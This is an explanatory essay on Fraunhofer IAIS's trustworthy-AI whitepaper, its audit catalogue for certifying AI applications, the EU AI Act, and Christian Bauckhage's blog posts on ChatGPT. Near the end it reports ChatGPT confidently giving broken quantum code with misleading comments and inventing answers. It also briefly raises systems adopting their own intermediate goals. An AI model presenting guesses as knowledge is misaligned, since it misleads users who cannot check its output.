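# Christian Bauckhage and the Fraunhofer IAIS work on trustworthy AI and AI certification

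## Who is Christian Bauckhage, and what was his part in the 2019 whitepaper on trustworthy AI?

Christian Bauckhage is a computer scientist who works on pattern recognition and machine learning. He is a professor in Bonn and lead scientist for machine learning at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), and he helps direct the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage*, he studied computer science and physics in Bielefeld, took his doctorate there in 2002, and worked at York University in Toronto and at Deutsche Telekom's laboratories in Berlin before Bonn appointed him in 2008. He has more than 200 publications. The list in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage* ranges from software that checks financial reports for contradictions to drone images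 of diseased sugar beet, and it includes a 2021 book chapter in German, written with Johannes Fürnkranz and Gerhard Paaß, on trustworthy, transparent and robust machine learning. According to the Lamarr Institute's 2026 summary, he now works on hybrid learning systems (which combine data with other knowledge), quantum computing and multi-agent systems.

Three institutions come up repeatedly below. IAIS, in Sankt Augustin near Bonn, does applied AI research for companies and public bodies and is part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German research organisation. KI.NRW is an AI platform that the state of North Rhine-Westphalia set up in late 2018 and still funds, and IAIS runs its office. The Lamarr Institute is a research centre. According to the Bonn-Aachen computing school b-it, it grew out of a temporary project called ML2R and now has permanent funding from the federal government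 and the state.

In July 2019 a team from IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne published a short whitepaper, *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, under the KI.NRW name, on how one might certify AI applications as trustworthy. To certify a system, an independent body audits it and formally states that it meets a set standard. An AI system is trustworthy if its makers can show that it is reliable, secure, fair, transparent, protective of data and under human control, to the degree its use demands. Cremers, Englander and colleagues begin by observing that users cannot check these properties themselves, because the data are too large and the models too complex, but that professional, neutral inspectors could. The state also had a commercial interest in certification. The economics minister, Andreas Pinkwart, wrote in his welcome to the whitepaper that it would help establish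 "AI made in Germany" as a quality mark.

Bauckhage is not among the thirteen people who signed the whitepaper, and nothing in it should count as his view. Nine of the thirteen worked at IAIS, three at the University of Bonn and one, the law professor Frauke Rostalski, at Cologne. Rostalski led the project with Maximilian Poretschkin of IAIS and Jan Voosholz of Bonn. She wrote the foreword with the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel and Stefan Wrobel, the director of IAIS.

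Bauckhage is also missing from the related documents. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), the press release that announced the plan in May, quotes Gabriel, Rostalski and the institute's deputy director, Dirk Hecker. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Building trust in artificial intelligence*, the release that accompanied the whitepaper, does not include him in its list of the people responsible at each institution. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues' *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which turned the proposal into an audit catalogue, has fourteen authors, and he is not among them. DIN's *Certified AI* lists partners in the later certification project by chair instead of by name, but the computer science chair appears to be Wrobel's.

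So the documented link is institutional. Bauckhage holds a senior post at the institute that led the project, directs the Lamarr Institute alongside Wrobel, and has published on other subjects with at least three of the thirteen (Armin Cremers, Hecker and Wrobel). He may well have discussed the whitepaper with them, but there is no public record of it. He later became speaker of Bonn's AI Think Tank, a role that brings computer scientists together with lawyers and philosophers. The think tank, which does not certify anything, advises the university's leadership on its own use of AI, as he explained in the University of Bonn's *AI is a Must-Have for Anyone Who Wants to Do Top-Level Research* (2025).

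### Why learned models resist ordinary testing

In machine learning, an algorithm builds a model from many examples, called training data, whereas in conventional software a programmer writes the rules. The model then computes an output for each new input. Cremers and colleagues mainly have deep neural networks in mind. These consist of artificial neurons, simulated in software, with weighted connections between them. Training adjusts up to millions of these weights (far more in today's largest models) until the outputs fit the examples.

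The authors distinguish the AI component from the AI application. The component is the trained model with its calculation methods, plus any processing just before and after. The application is everything built around the component, including the modules that call it, process its results and interact with the user. These outer modules produce the behaviour that people see. They are also responsible for detecting and working around failures of the component, and for reacting to faults and emergencies. An application can be part of a larger system. Pedestrian recognition, for example, might be used in a self-driving car, a drone or a property surveillance system, and an error would have different consequences in each. An assessor must therefore first define the boundaries of the application within the system and of the component within the application.

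The distinction also limits the claim that ordinary testing fails. Software testers normally take a program apart and verify the pieces one at a time, and they can still do that with the outer modules. They can't do it with the component, because a trained network has no separately verifiable units. No particular group of weights has the job of, say, recognising stop signs. Testers also generally can't write down a formula that specifies the inputs on which the model is reliable. Cremers and colleagues cite a case in which a few inconspicuous stickers on traffic signs completely confused a sign recognition system.

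They replace modular testing with statistical testing. The tester runs the model on separate test data, which should have the same distribution as the training data, and measures how well it does. Another of their examples shows a gap in this method. An image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a watermark in the pictures instead of by the shape of the animal. Test images from the same collection would have carried the same watermark, so the classifier would have passed. A good score on test data that matches the training data is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in the street or the clinic, where the data may differ.

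The whitepaper discusses the general problem as dependence on training data. If the training examples do not represent what the system meets in operation, its results may be biased, so the whitepaper recommends that operators regularly check whether the two distributions have drifted apart. Such checks help with slow drift but help less when a model relies on a watermark, because someone then has to examine what the model is using. That is difficult because many models are black boxes, whose behaviour can be observed but whose path from input to answer is unclear. One remedy is a second model, an "explanation model", that calculates which parts of an input decided the result. Another is to avoid certain kinds of model in some applications.

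A learned model's output is also probabilistic. The model returns an approximate answer with varying uncertainty, and often no definite right answer exists to compare it with. The component could instead return its best few alternatives with a confidence estimate, so that a person can choose. In a fully automated application, nobody is there to make that choice, so the designers have to build a way to handle doubtful cases into the surrounding system.

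The hardest case is a model that keeps learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up numerous racist phrases from its users within one day, and the company shut it down. Cremers and colleagues call the controlled use of such systems an unsolved challenge and describe continuous human monitoring as the best available safeguard. These systems are also hard to certify, because an auditor examines a model on a given day, and the certificate is soon out of date if the model keeps changing.

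### The six audit areas

The 2019 whitepaper proposes that inspectors examine an AI application under six headings, called audit areas. The overarching question is whether the application respects social values and laws.

Autonomy and control concerns the people who use the system. The authors consider it misleading to call robots and vehicles "autonomous", as engineers do, because these machines choose only the means to a goal that humans set. They see a risk that the application will steer people's choice of their own goals and means. An inspector would check whether users might come to trust the system too much, form emotional ties to it or lose some of their freedom to decide. The division of tasks between person and machine has to be clear. Users need to know their rights, how to intervene and how to complain. They must be able to withdraw consent in degrees and to switch the application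 off entirely.

Fairness starts from the legal principle of equal treatment, which forbids treating like cases differently, or different cases alike, without an objective reason. A person's surname, religion or gender must not improve or worsen an evaluation. Voice control has to cope with accents, and face recognition should not err more often for one skin colour than for another. Such faults come from historical data that contain prejudice or too few examples of some group. To make the principle testable, the developer first identifies the groups that need protection. These can include companies, for instance where software sets prices on a digital marketplace. The developer then quantifies the chosen definition of fairness. Group fairness requires comparable results across groups, such as a similar "hit probability" in each, while individual fairness requires the same treatment for the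 same individuals.

Cremers and colleagues do not rank the two definitions, which can conflict. Suppose two groups of loan applicants have different average credit scores. A lender may need a different cut-off for each group to approve the same share of both, and then two people with identical scores could get different answers. An inspector who applies one definition may therefore fail a system that an inspector using the other would pass.

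Transparency covers two demands. One is that people should know that they are dealing with an AI application, what it is for, whom it is meant for and what its risks are. The other concerns the application's inner workings. If it affects the rights and interests of third parties, it must as a rule be possible to trace how it works, but the maker does not have to open it to outsiders unless a predominant public interest calls for it. Users have to understand an output well enough to give or refuse informed consent, and highlighting the decisive passages in the input may be enough for that. Experts need to be able to explain and document the system's general behaviour, but not to predict each output. The press release of July 2019 overstated these requirements. Fraunhofer IAIS wrote that the user must find the results fully interpretable, traceable and reproducible, which is far more than the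 whitepaper requires and probably more than anyone could deliver for a deep neural network.

The whitepaper treats reliability as a property of the component, covering the correctness of the outputs, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, and its robustness to errors, unexpected situations and adversarial attacks (inputs altered to make it fail). An inspector would want target values for each. The developer would also have to describe the area of application as precisely and formally as possible, so that one can judge whether the training and test data cover it. Cremers and colleagues concede that translating requirements into numbers is "never complete by nature". They ask for repeated checks in operation and a fallback if the model shows weaknesses.

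Security means protecting the system against attack and protecting people from the system. It covers failures that fall outside reliability because the component cannot handle them internally. An inspector would check that the surrounding modules contain the damage from such failures. Security also covers information leaks. Many usable IT security standards already existed in 2019, but they did not address the specific features of AI, so the plan was to collect the essential requirements from them and add what was missing.

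Data protection covers personal data, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its German counterpart, and also trade secrets such as machine data that reveal a factory's error rates. The special danger of AI is that it links data that nobody had linked before. The whitepaper gives the example of typing patterns, which can re-identify people with roughly 95 percent reliability, so a database of them could reveal who typed an anonymous sample. A trained model can permit the same kind of inference even if it contains no personal data. The audit would establish whether the developer has analysed and documented these risks, but the organisation's data protection officer would still take the final decision. The whitepaper is stricter than the law on one point, because it allows access to personal data only with the owner's consent, whereas consent is one of several legal grounds under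 the EU regulation.

### Proportionality

These demands can conflict. Cremers and colleagues give the example of black-box models, which are in many cases more accurate and more robust than rule-based ones but harder to interpret. A user's wish to understand a system can also conflict with the maker's interest in protecting trade secrets. To resolve such conflicts, they use proportionality, a principle of German constitutional law. Lawyers usually apply it in steps, asking whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it is suited to that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden is reasonable given the gain. Cremers and colleagues do not go through these steps, but their rules on transparency follow the same principle. An application that affects third parties may be opaque in exceptional cases, if that is proportionate once someone has weighed the conflicting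 interests.

Suppose, for example, that a lender's model turns down loan applicants. The model affects their interests, so it ought to be traceable, but the lender replies that an opaque model predicts defaults better. An inspector would then ask how much better, what a wrongly rejected applicant loses, and whether an explanation model would give most of the benefit with less harm to the applicants. The answer could differ for a film recommender, as the authors intend, because they hold that different contexts need a different balance and that nobody can settle individual cases from above.

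That makes sense as law, but it fits poorly with another purpose of the certificate, which is to let customers compare applications from different providers. Two careful inspectors can weigh the same interests and reach different conclusions, and the whitepaper has no procedure for keeping their judgments consistent.

### What the whitepaper adds to the EU guidelines, and what it leaves out

Three months earlier, in April 2019, a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Cremers and colleagues build on these guidelines but find them too general. In their reading, the expert group did not deal with law, let alone the details of national legal systems, and did not state ethical requirements in a form that an inspector could apply. They claim to go further by relating ethics to law and describing each area more concretely.

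The claim about breadth holds up, since the whitepaper's argument relies on proportionality, equal treatment and the guarantee of human dignity in Germany's constitution. Its depth is more uneven. An inspector could begin to use the rules on transparency and the two steps for fairness, but none of the six areas comes with a threshold or a prescribed test. Two of the expert group's seven requirements, accountability and societal and environmental well-being, have no audit area of their own. The whitepaper does discuss liability as a legal problem, and it names the environment and constitutional democracy among the interests that certification should protect. However, an application could satisfy all six areas without any check of its electricity use.

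The authors also deliberately leave out some broader questions. Because they consider only specific applications for set tasks, they do not discuss whether humans have moral obligations to intelligent machines, whether a machine could be a moral agent with rights, or whether anyone should try to build general intelligence. They also reject the idea of programming a complete ethics into a machine. They argue that ethics changes with historical experience and that people disagree about the correct moral system, so no code could return a yes or no to every problem. Gabriel had said in the press release of May 2019 that the ethics of an AI must fit the ethical standards of its users, but the authors are not relativists, and they hold any new guideline to human rights as a universal framework.

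Given the stated purpose, leaving out the moral status of machines does no harm, since an inspector of a traffic sign recogniser does not need to know whether it has rights. Excluding general intelligence is a bigger problem, because the method depends on the set task. Without one, a developer cannot describe the area of application precisely, and an inspector cannot say whether the test data cover it or which groups the system might treat unfairly. A model that can draft contracts, write code and give medical advice has no such set task. One could still certify a particular product built on it, but the scheme would not cover the underlying model or any faults it passes on to other products. The authors remark in their introduction that AI research was making applications more general and easier to transfer to new contexts, but they did not follow this up. Their premise that machines choose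 only the means to a goal leaves a similar gap, as no audit area would have an inspector look for intermediate goals that a system adopts on its own.

The refusal to program ethics is easier to defend, and it fits the case-by-case weighing that proportionality requires. But a certificate is either granted or refused, so somebody has to decide how much unfairness or opacity is too much for a given use. The whitepaper leaves that decision to the audit catalogue, which its authors hoped to publish in early 2020.

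## How did the proposal become a testing procedure, and does it lead to a certificate?

Fraunhofer IAIS and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's national cybersecurity authority, planned to produce the audit catalogue together for early 2020. They wanted to write quality and security standards that technical inspection bodies could later use to judge AI applications. Fraunhofer IAIS described a seal of quality for trustworthy AI as a central part of KI.NRW's work. The catalogue came out in July 2021, about a year and a half late. As far as the public documents show, nobody has yet issued a certificate based on it.

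### From the plan to the catalogue

In November 2020 the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, and Stefan Wrobel of IAIS signed an agreement to develop test procedures that could serve as a basis for technical standards. The press release on the agreement, *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2020), also announced ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), a project in which companies would define the tests they needed and carry out pilot assessments. Wrobel promised the first tests with companies for 2021.

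The project began in March 2021 with money from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It was due to end in February 2026, but according to DIN, the German standards institute, it now runs until December 2026. IAIS coordinates it, and DIN, RWTH Aachen and the universities of Bonn and Cologne are partners. The BSI is only an associated partner, as are about 25 organisations from telecommunications, finance, the chemical industry and other fields. The catalogue's authors all come from IAIS or the University of Bonn, and none from the BSI.

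An English edition of the catalogue, more than 160 pages long, followed in January 2023. That year, Headecke, Mock and colleagues described software tools and a platform for running the tests in *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, and Fraunhofer presented such tools at the Hannover trade fair with *Designing Trustworthy and Transparent AI Systems Using Assessment Tools* (2023). Assessors need these tools because the catalogue mostly specifies what to measure and document, and they have to do the measuring themselves. Two more whitepapers, discussed below, cover applications built with very large general models (2024) and day-to-day development and operation (2026).

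### How an assessment works

The developer first writes a short profile of the application. It covers the task, the inputs and outputs, the intended setting and people's role in supervising the system. It also lists settings where nobody should use the system and specifies whether the model keeps learning after release.

The next step is to rate each of the six audit areas' need for protection as low, medium or high. The rating depends on how much damage a malfunction could do. Poretschkin and colleagues took this approach from the BSI's scheme for ordinary IT security. For fairness, automated lending and visa decisions rate high, speech recognition rates medium, and software that predicts machine failures rates low. An area with a low rating drops out of the assessment. Reliability can never rate low, because a system whose errors did no harm could be replaced with a generator of random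 outputs.

A mistaken rating at this stage does a lot of damage because nobody looks at the area again. The catalogue gives personalised advertising as an example of a low need for fairness, provided the system processes no data that reveal age, gender, origin or similar traits. But an advertising system may be able to infer gender from browsing habits and then show well-paid jobs mainly to men, which an assessor who took the example at face value would not discover.

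For the areas that remain, the developer works through a list of narrower risk areas, nineteen in all. Reliability has five: errors on normal inputs, errors on disturbed or manipulated inputs, inputs the model was never meant to handle, poor estimates of its own uncertainty, and decline over time. The developer identifies the risks that matter for this application and states what remaining risk would be acceptable.

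These objectives then have to become criteria, with numbers where possible. The catalogue lists established measures but sets no pass marks. Poretschkin and colleagues explain why with an example from the German standardisation roadmap for AI. BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one, and the roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. The right threshold therefore depends on the use, even when the task and the measure stay the same. So the developer chooses both the measure and the target range, and has to justify them.

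After that, the developer documents the measures taken, grouped by whether they concern the data, the AI component, the software around it or the system's operation. Some measures need only a written explanation, while others need a test report or a defined process for after release. An outside assessor can check whether the documentation is plausible and complete, or run independent tests, which gives more assurance.

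The assessment ends by classing the remaining risk in each area as negligible, acceptable though not negligible, or unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable in any area rated medium or high, the system may not be called trustworthy. If the risk is negligible in all of those areas, the system passes. A system with risks in the middle class passes only if the developer plausibly shows that a conflict between objectives makes them unavoidable, for instance because more transparency would make attacks easier. Taken literally, this is strict, because a system would fail if its developer left such a risk in place merely to save money. But the result depends heavily on which risks count as negligible, and that is again a matter of judgement.

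### An invented example: credit scoring

Suppose a lender's software approves 80 of 100 creditworthy applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. Lending has a high need for protection under fairness, so the developer must choose a definition of fairness and a way to measure it. The catalogue lists nineteen definitions. One of them, equal opportunity, compares how often the system rejects creditworthy applicants in each group. The rejection rates here are 20 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points.

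The developer also proposes how large a gap to tolerate. The system misses its target if the limit is 5 points but meets it if the limit is 25. The developer has to argue that the limit suits the use and that the chosen approach is compatible with equal-treatment law. An assessor can reject the argument, but the catalogue contains no limit to use instead.

The gap is hard to measure because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it does not directly know how many rejected applicants were creditworthy. It also has to know each applicant's group, which conflicts with the aim of collecting as little personal data as possible.

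Suppose each group also contains 100 applicants who would default, and the software approves 10 from each group. To close the gap, the lender lowers the cut-off score for group B. The software then approves 20 more creditworthy applicants and, say, 25 more who would default.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
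| Future defaulters approved | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 89% | 86% | 70% |

The system now satisfies equal opportunity. However, it approves future defaulters in group B far more often than in group A, so it violates predictive equality, another definition on the list, which it satisfied before. It also makes more mistakes about group B overall, which counts against it under reliability. The extra defaults hurt both the borrowers and the bank.

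The lender could also close the measured gap by raising the cut-off for group A until only 60 of its creditworthy applicants get a loan, but nobody in group B would be better off. An assessor therefore has to look at both rates as well as the difference between them. Better data on group B might help more than either change, because a model that separates good risks from bad ones more accurately can approve more good risks without approving more bad ones.

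Poretschkin and colleagues think that a lender might also, after careful consideration, accept a less accurate model if experts can interpret it.

### Pilots, and the case of BITMARCK

In his foreword to the English edition, Andreas Pinkwart, by then the former economics minister, wrote that IAIS scientists had already applied the catalogue successfully in initial pilot assessments with companies. He did not name the companies or systems, or report any findings. It would be useful to know whether any system failed, because customers learn very little from a test that every system passes.

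*Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented use. The IT company BITMARCK built the six areas into its own development process with help from IAIS, rather than having a finished product audited. BITMARCK serves more than 80 percent of Germany's statutory health insurers, and its systems handle the data of around 35 million insured people.

BITMARCK divides each AI project into six phases, from the first idea to pilot or full operation. At the start of each phase, the team works through a set of "decision records", short forms covering the risks relevant to it. In the idea phase, for example, the team might consider whether the system will use personal data and whom a wrong decision could harm. It records its decisions, the reasons for them and the follow-up. The team also maintains a profile of the system, diagrams of its architecture and a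 data sheet. It cannot move to the next phase until it meets a checklist of minimum requirements, some of which concern the system's measured quality.

The company tried this with one team, under close guidance, and then extended it to others. Lisa Prepens, a data scientist there, described the decision records as an enormous amount of work at first, partly because their relevance to the project was not always clear. The next phase was easier because most of it built on earlier answers. BITMARCK also found that if a team fills in the records just before the end of a phase, it may use them to justify decisions it has already made, because changing course by then would be expensive.

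This is a believable and useful report on office practice, but weak evidence that the catalogue makes AI systems more trustworthy. The chapter's author, Sermad Abbas, works at BITMARCK, and he doesn't say how many faults the process caught or compare it with projects that didn't use it. Fink and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their approach has already proved an effective framework for developing trustworthy and safe AI. The case supports the more modest claim that developers in a heavily regulated company can work with the approach.

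### Has anyone issued a certificate?

An assessment need not end in a certificate. In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, Poretschkin lists a report, a quality seal and a certificate as possible outcomes. IAIS itself sells customers a "scientific evaluation report" on their system, according to its *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*. Neither IAIS nor the BSI nor any inspection company appears to have certified an AI application on the basis of the catalogue.

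There is a good reason for this besides delay. A certificate requires a set standard, but the catalogue gives each developer a method for arriving at criteria for one application, which is not a standard in the usual sense. Two lenders could both pass with different definitions of fairness and different tolerated gaps, so their certificates would not be comparable. One of the aims DIN lists for ZERTIFIZIERTE KI is a testing framework that makes results comparable, which suggests that the partners see the problem too.

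Others have developed their own schemes. Frischknecht-Gruber (2024) presented one developed with the company CertX AG at a symposium whose proceedings four IAIS researchers edited. Know Center's *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026) sets out the rules for a seal that the research centre awards to organisations that apply.

### Objections

Setting a threshold is a value judgement, and the catalogue lets the party with the strongest interest in a lenient threshold set it first. Poretschkin and colleagues have a partial reply. No single number would suit every use, and they require an authority within the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks. They also want the interests of all key stakeholders to be considered. But a rejected loan applicant has no say in how large a gap is tolerated. Standards can differ even within one institute. The catalogue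 includes full autonomy, as in robot vacuum cleaners and high-frequency trading, among four levels of autonomy that may suit an application, whereas Fink and colleagues write that the final decision must always rest with a human. I think the objection that thresholds depend on value judgements is correct, but it applies to every possible test. The practical remedy is to publish the chosen limits, and to have legislators or standards bodies set minimum values where people's rights are at stake.

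A certificate can go out of date even if the model stops learning at release, because the world changes around it. The catalogue's example is a new law that forbids insurers from charging men and women different premiums. Five of the six areas therefore include a check on how the operator will deal with change. Fink and colleagues add that an operator can use standard statistical tests to compare incoming data with the training data, and can set thresholds that trigger an alarm or retraining.

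That partly answers the objection. Monitoring can show that the old verdict no longer holds, but retraining produces a model that no assessor has examined. A system can also pass before it goes into operation. The assessor then mainly judges whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient, not whether anyone carries it out. A certificate for a changing system would need to state which changes invalidate it, and someone would have to check the system again after it was issued.

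General-purpose models lack a set task, so Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), most of them at IAIS, propose assessing the applications that developers build with these models. This makes the method usable for many products, such as an assistant that summarises insurance claims. But developers often buy access to the model from another company, and if that company replaces the model, the assessment may lapse even though the developer has changed nothing. The 2021 catalogue also assumes that an application contains one AI component. An assessor can use it to examine several components separately, but it does not cover how they interact. This is a serious gap now that companies use teams of AI agents, because some failures arise only when the agents interact.

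Finally, a voluntary label helps people who can choose. A hospital can refuse to buy diagnostic software without a seal, but its patients usually cannot refuse the software, and a job applicant may not know that an employer uses software to screen applications. Large buyers protect others when they insist on a label, and the catalogue rates risks by their effects on everyone concerned, not only on paying users. But neither safeguard helps when the buyer benefits from the fault, as an employer content with a cheap and biased filter does. The assessment has to be compulsory in those cases.

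### The EU AI Act and the missing standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as emotion recognition at work, and strictly regulates "high-risk" ones, which include many systems for hiring and lending. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must run a quality management system. Much of this overlaps with the six audit areas. Poretschkin and colleagues compared their catalogue with the 2021 draft of the law and found that the catalogue fully covered four of the points required in the technical documentation and partly covered a fifth.

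For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, however, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The lender's software in the example could therefore reach the market legally without any independent body examining the 20-point gap. This falls short of the neutral inspection envisaged in the 2019 whitepaper.

The AI Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised European standards. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The standards have been slow to appear. In February 2026 Fink and colleagues still expected the EU to publish them over the coming months and years, and warned that companies might have to change their processes again. Under the Act as passed, most high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by other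 EU safety laws in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, to allow time to finish the standards and other guidance.

IAIS can contribute to standardisation through the ZERTIFIZIERTE KI project. DIN organises groups of companies and other users who discuss the project's results and try them on real cases, and it intends to bring the relevant results into European and international standardisation. Informing standards may turn out to be the catalogue's main use. A standard could set the measures and minimum values that the catalogue leaves open, at least for a narrow field such as consumer credit, and an inspection body could then certify systems against them.

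## What does Bauckhage say about when AI can be trusted?

Bauckhage has written mainly for users, who must decide whether to believe an AI system's answer, whereas the IAIS team wrote its audit catalogue for developers and assessors. He advises users to use AI systems freely but check what they produce. He gives his reasons in blog posts, slides and interviews, so they are less worked out than they would be in a research paper, and some conflict.

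### The handbook chapter of 2021

Bauckhage was writing about trust in machine learning before chatbots made it a public topic. His chapter with Fürnkranz and Paaß, *Vertrauenswürdiges, transparentes und robustes Maschinelles Lernen* (2021), takes up 29 pages of the sixth edition of the *Handbuch der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, a German handbook of AI first published in 1993. The editors write in their preface, dated July 2020, that a new team turned two older chapters on neural networks and machine learning into three, which cover the foundations of machine learning, deep neural networks, and trust. Bauckhage co-wrote all three, according to the Fraunhofer IAIS publication list.

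The handbook also has a chapter on ethical questions. It therefore presents trustworthiness as part of the technical subject, which students of machine learning should learn along with how networks train. The book went online in December 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Bauckhage's statements about chatbots all come later.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

Between 27 January and 24 February 2023, Bauckhage published weekly posts about ChatGPT on the Lamarr Institute's blog. In the second, he describes a language model as a mathematical description of what sentences typically look like. He gives the example of a sentence in which somebody comes home and their ___ is waiting at the door and wants to be petted. The missing word is very likely "dog", perhaps "cat", and certainly not "goldfish". People know this because they have encountered many such sentences, and a neural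 network can learn the same probabilities from billions of snippets of text, without explicit rules of grammar.

Bauckhage later made the same point with a holiday postcard in *KI in der Verwaltung* ("AI in public administration"), an undated set of slides that lists a model from 2025. After "Viele liebe" (roughly "much love"), the next word is very probably "Grüße", and after "Grüße Eure" it is probably a woman's first name. The card is from Tanja. Bauckhage doesn't use the example to explain false statements, but it explains them well. The pattern makes a name likely but doesn't determine which one, so a model that has to write something may well write "Julia", which looks just as right as "Tanja" to anyone who doesn't know the family.

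Bauckhage concludes in the slides that the knowledge in a language model is "merely" statistical and not factual, and that ChatGPT is neither an encyclopaedia nor a search engine. This is a fair account of where the answers come from, but it doesn't mean they are all unreliable. A model whose training data names the capital of France many thousands of times will name it correctly. However, users can't tell from the wording of an answer whether it is based on thousands of examples or none.

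### The quantum computing code

Bauckhage's best evidence is a mistake of his own, which he described in his fifth *ChatGPT* post, on 24 February 2023. In December 2022, in one of his first conversations with the chatbot, he asked it about quantum computing, a subject he works on, and requested a diagram. It gave him text that read like the caption of a scientific illustration. He wasn't disappointed, since he knew ChatGPT couldn't draw, and the caption contained all the terms an expert would look for. When he asked for something better, it wrote a Python program that used qiskit, IBM's software library for quantum algorithms. The program looked as though a human expert had turned the earlier answer into code.

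The program was supposed to compute the logical AND of two quantum bits, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and otherwise 0. This is slightly more complicated on a quantum computer because quantum gates have to be reversible, and three different pairs of inputs give 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that result. The usual solution is to add a third quantum bit, set it to 0, and apply a gate that flips it only if the first two are both 1.

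Bauckhage was impressed and noticed nothing wrong. Two weeks later, while preparing a scientific talk on current developments in AI, he copied the code onto his slides, reread it carefully and found that it did not compute AND at all. Some of the explanatory comments in the code also misdescribed what the program was doing. He calls the answers "utter nonsense" and admits that the episode was embarrassing, because he works on AI and regularly writes qiskit code himself.

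From this he argues that other people are at greater risk. If the chatbot's confidence and apparent expertise misled him, he rather doubts that a student would notice such an error in homework, or a hobby investor in financial advice, though he says he doesn't know. He adds that he had seen many YouTube videos in which people repeated what "the AI" had told them without seeming to question it.

Bauckhage is surely right that laypeople are less able to recognise a false answer outside their own field. Whether they are also as ready to believe it is an open question, because one professor's experience and some videos can't settle how sceptical students or investors are. In one respect the story is more worrying than his own reading of it, because it suggests that an expert with no reason to look closely may do no better than a layperson. He had the necessary expertise in December, but it didn't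 help him until two weeks later, when having to show the code to colleagues gave him a reason to look closely.

The error was also relatively easy to find. Anybody with a quantum simulator can run such a program on all four pairs of inputs and check that the result is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Bauckhage doesn't mention doing this. An incorrect program often fails a test within seconds, whereas an investor may wait years to learn that advice was bad, and even then the cause could be bad luck.

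His remedy is hybrid machine learning, which combines data, knowledge and the context of use in the learning process. He points to Stephen Wolfram's January 2023 sketch of how to join language models to knowledge-driven inference machines. He expects hybrid systems to be more robust, easier to explain and less biased, and to need so much less training data that smaller companies and public institutions could build them too.

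### Which errors count against a chatbot

Bauckhage was more forgiving in his first *ChatGPT* post, on 27 January 2023, four weeks before he told the story of the code. He wrote that he doesn't criticise the chatbot for its frequent factual errors, because people often don't know an answer either, especially if nobody taught it to them, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse, not to know everything. He does criticise answers that contradict themselves, because an intelligent person or program would notice the contradiction and avoid it.

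In the second post, he gives the example of a word analogy he tried with ChatGPT, built on a mouse, an elephant and the opposite of "big". The answer was "tiny", which he accepts, though "small" would have been better. But the justification was that a mouse is small compared with an elephant, that "tiny" is the opposite of "big", and that "small" is not. He thinks long answers like this are more a weakness than a strength, because they give the model more room to contradict itself.

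His ranking has some merit, because a contradiction is a useful warning sign that readers can spot without knowing the subject. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous an answer is, since a consistent falsehood does more harm than an answer that visibly contradicts itself. The quantum program fooled him in large part because it seemed to agree with the explanation before it.

The comparison with people also leaves out that a person who doesn't know an answer can say so, and most listeners would blame someone who invented one instead. By the fifth post, Bauckhage himself emphasizes the chatbot's confidence and warns readers to be careful even or especially when an answer looks convincing. That is hard to reconcile with excusing factual errors in general. Ignorance is excusable, but presenting a guess as knowledge is not, at least in a product that people consult for facts.

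This difference affects how one measures trustworthiness. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. The first answers 80 correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 20. The second answers only 60 correctly, but it responds "I don't know" to 36 and guesses wrongly on 4.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 60 |
| Admissions of ignorance | 0 | 36 |
| False answers | 20 | 4 |
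| Share of the answers given that are false | 20% | about 6% |
| Share of unknown questions on which it guesses | 100% | 10% |

Bauckhage's warning is about the bottom row of the table. The first model would score higher on an ordinary quiz, but one in five of its answers is false, and nothing marks those answers as false. The second model could well be safer for the student or the hobby investor in his post. A new model can therefore answer more questions correctly than the last without being any safer for people who take its answers at face value, and a test that counts only correct answers wouldn't show this.

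### What playful conversations can show

Bauckhage calls the chats in the second post "playful interactions driven by curiosity" and says they were not rigorous experiments.

Bauckhage's test of ChatGPT with a trophy and a bag shows why the caveat matters. He reconstructed from memory an example from a lecture on ambiguous sentences by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A trophy doesn't fit into a bag, and the chatbot has to work out what is too small. ChatGPT answered the plain version correctly but got a deliberately twisted version wrong, and it answered a further question with an invented story. Some days later, Bauckhage tried again with simpler wording. ChatGPT got the second question wrong again, but it identified the problem after he gave a hint. When he then asked whether it had learned something, its reply ended with the statement that the trophy and the bag were both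 too small.

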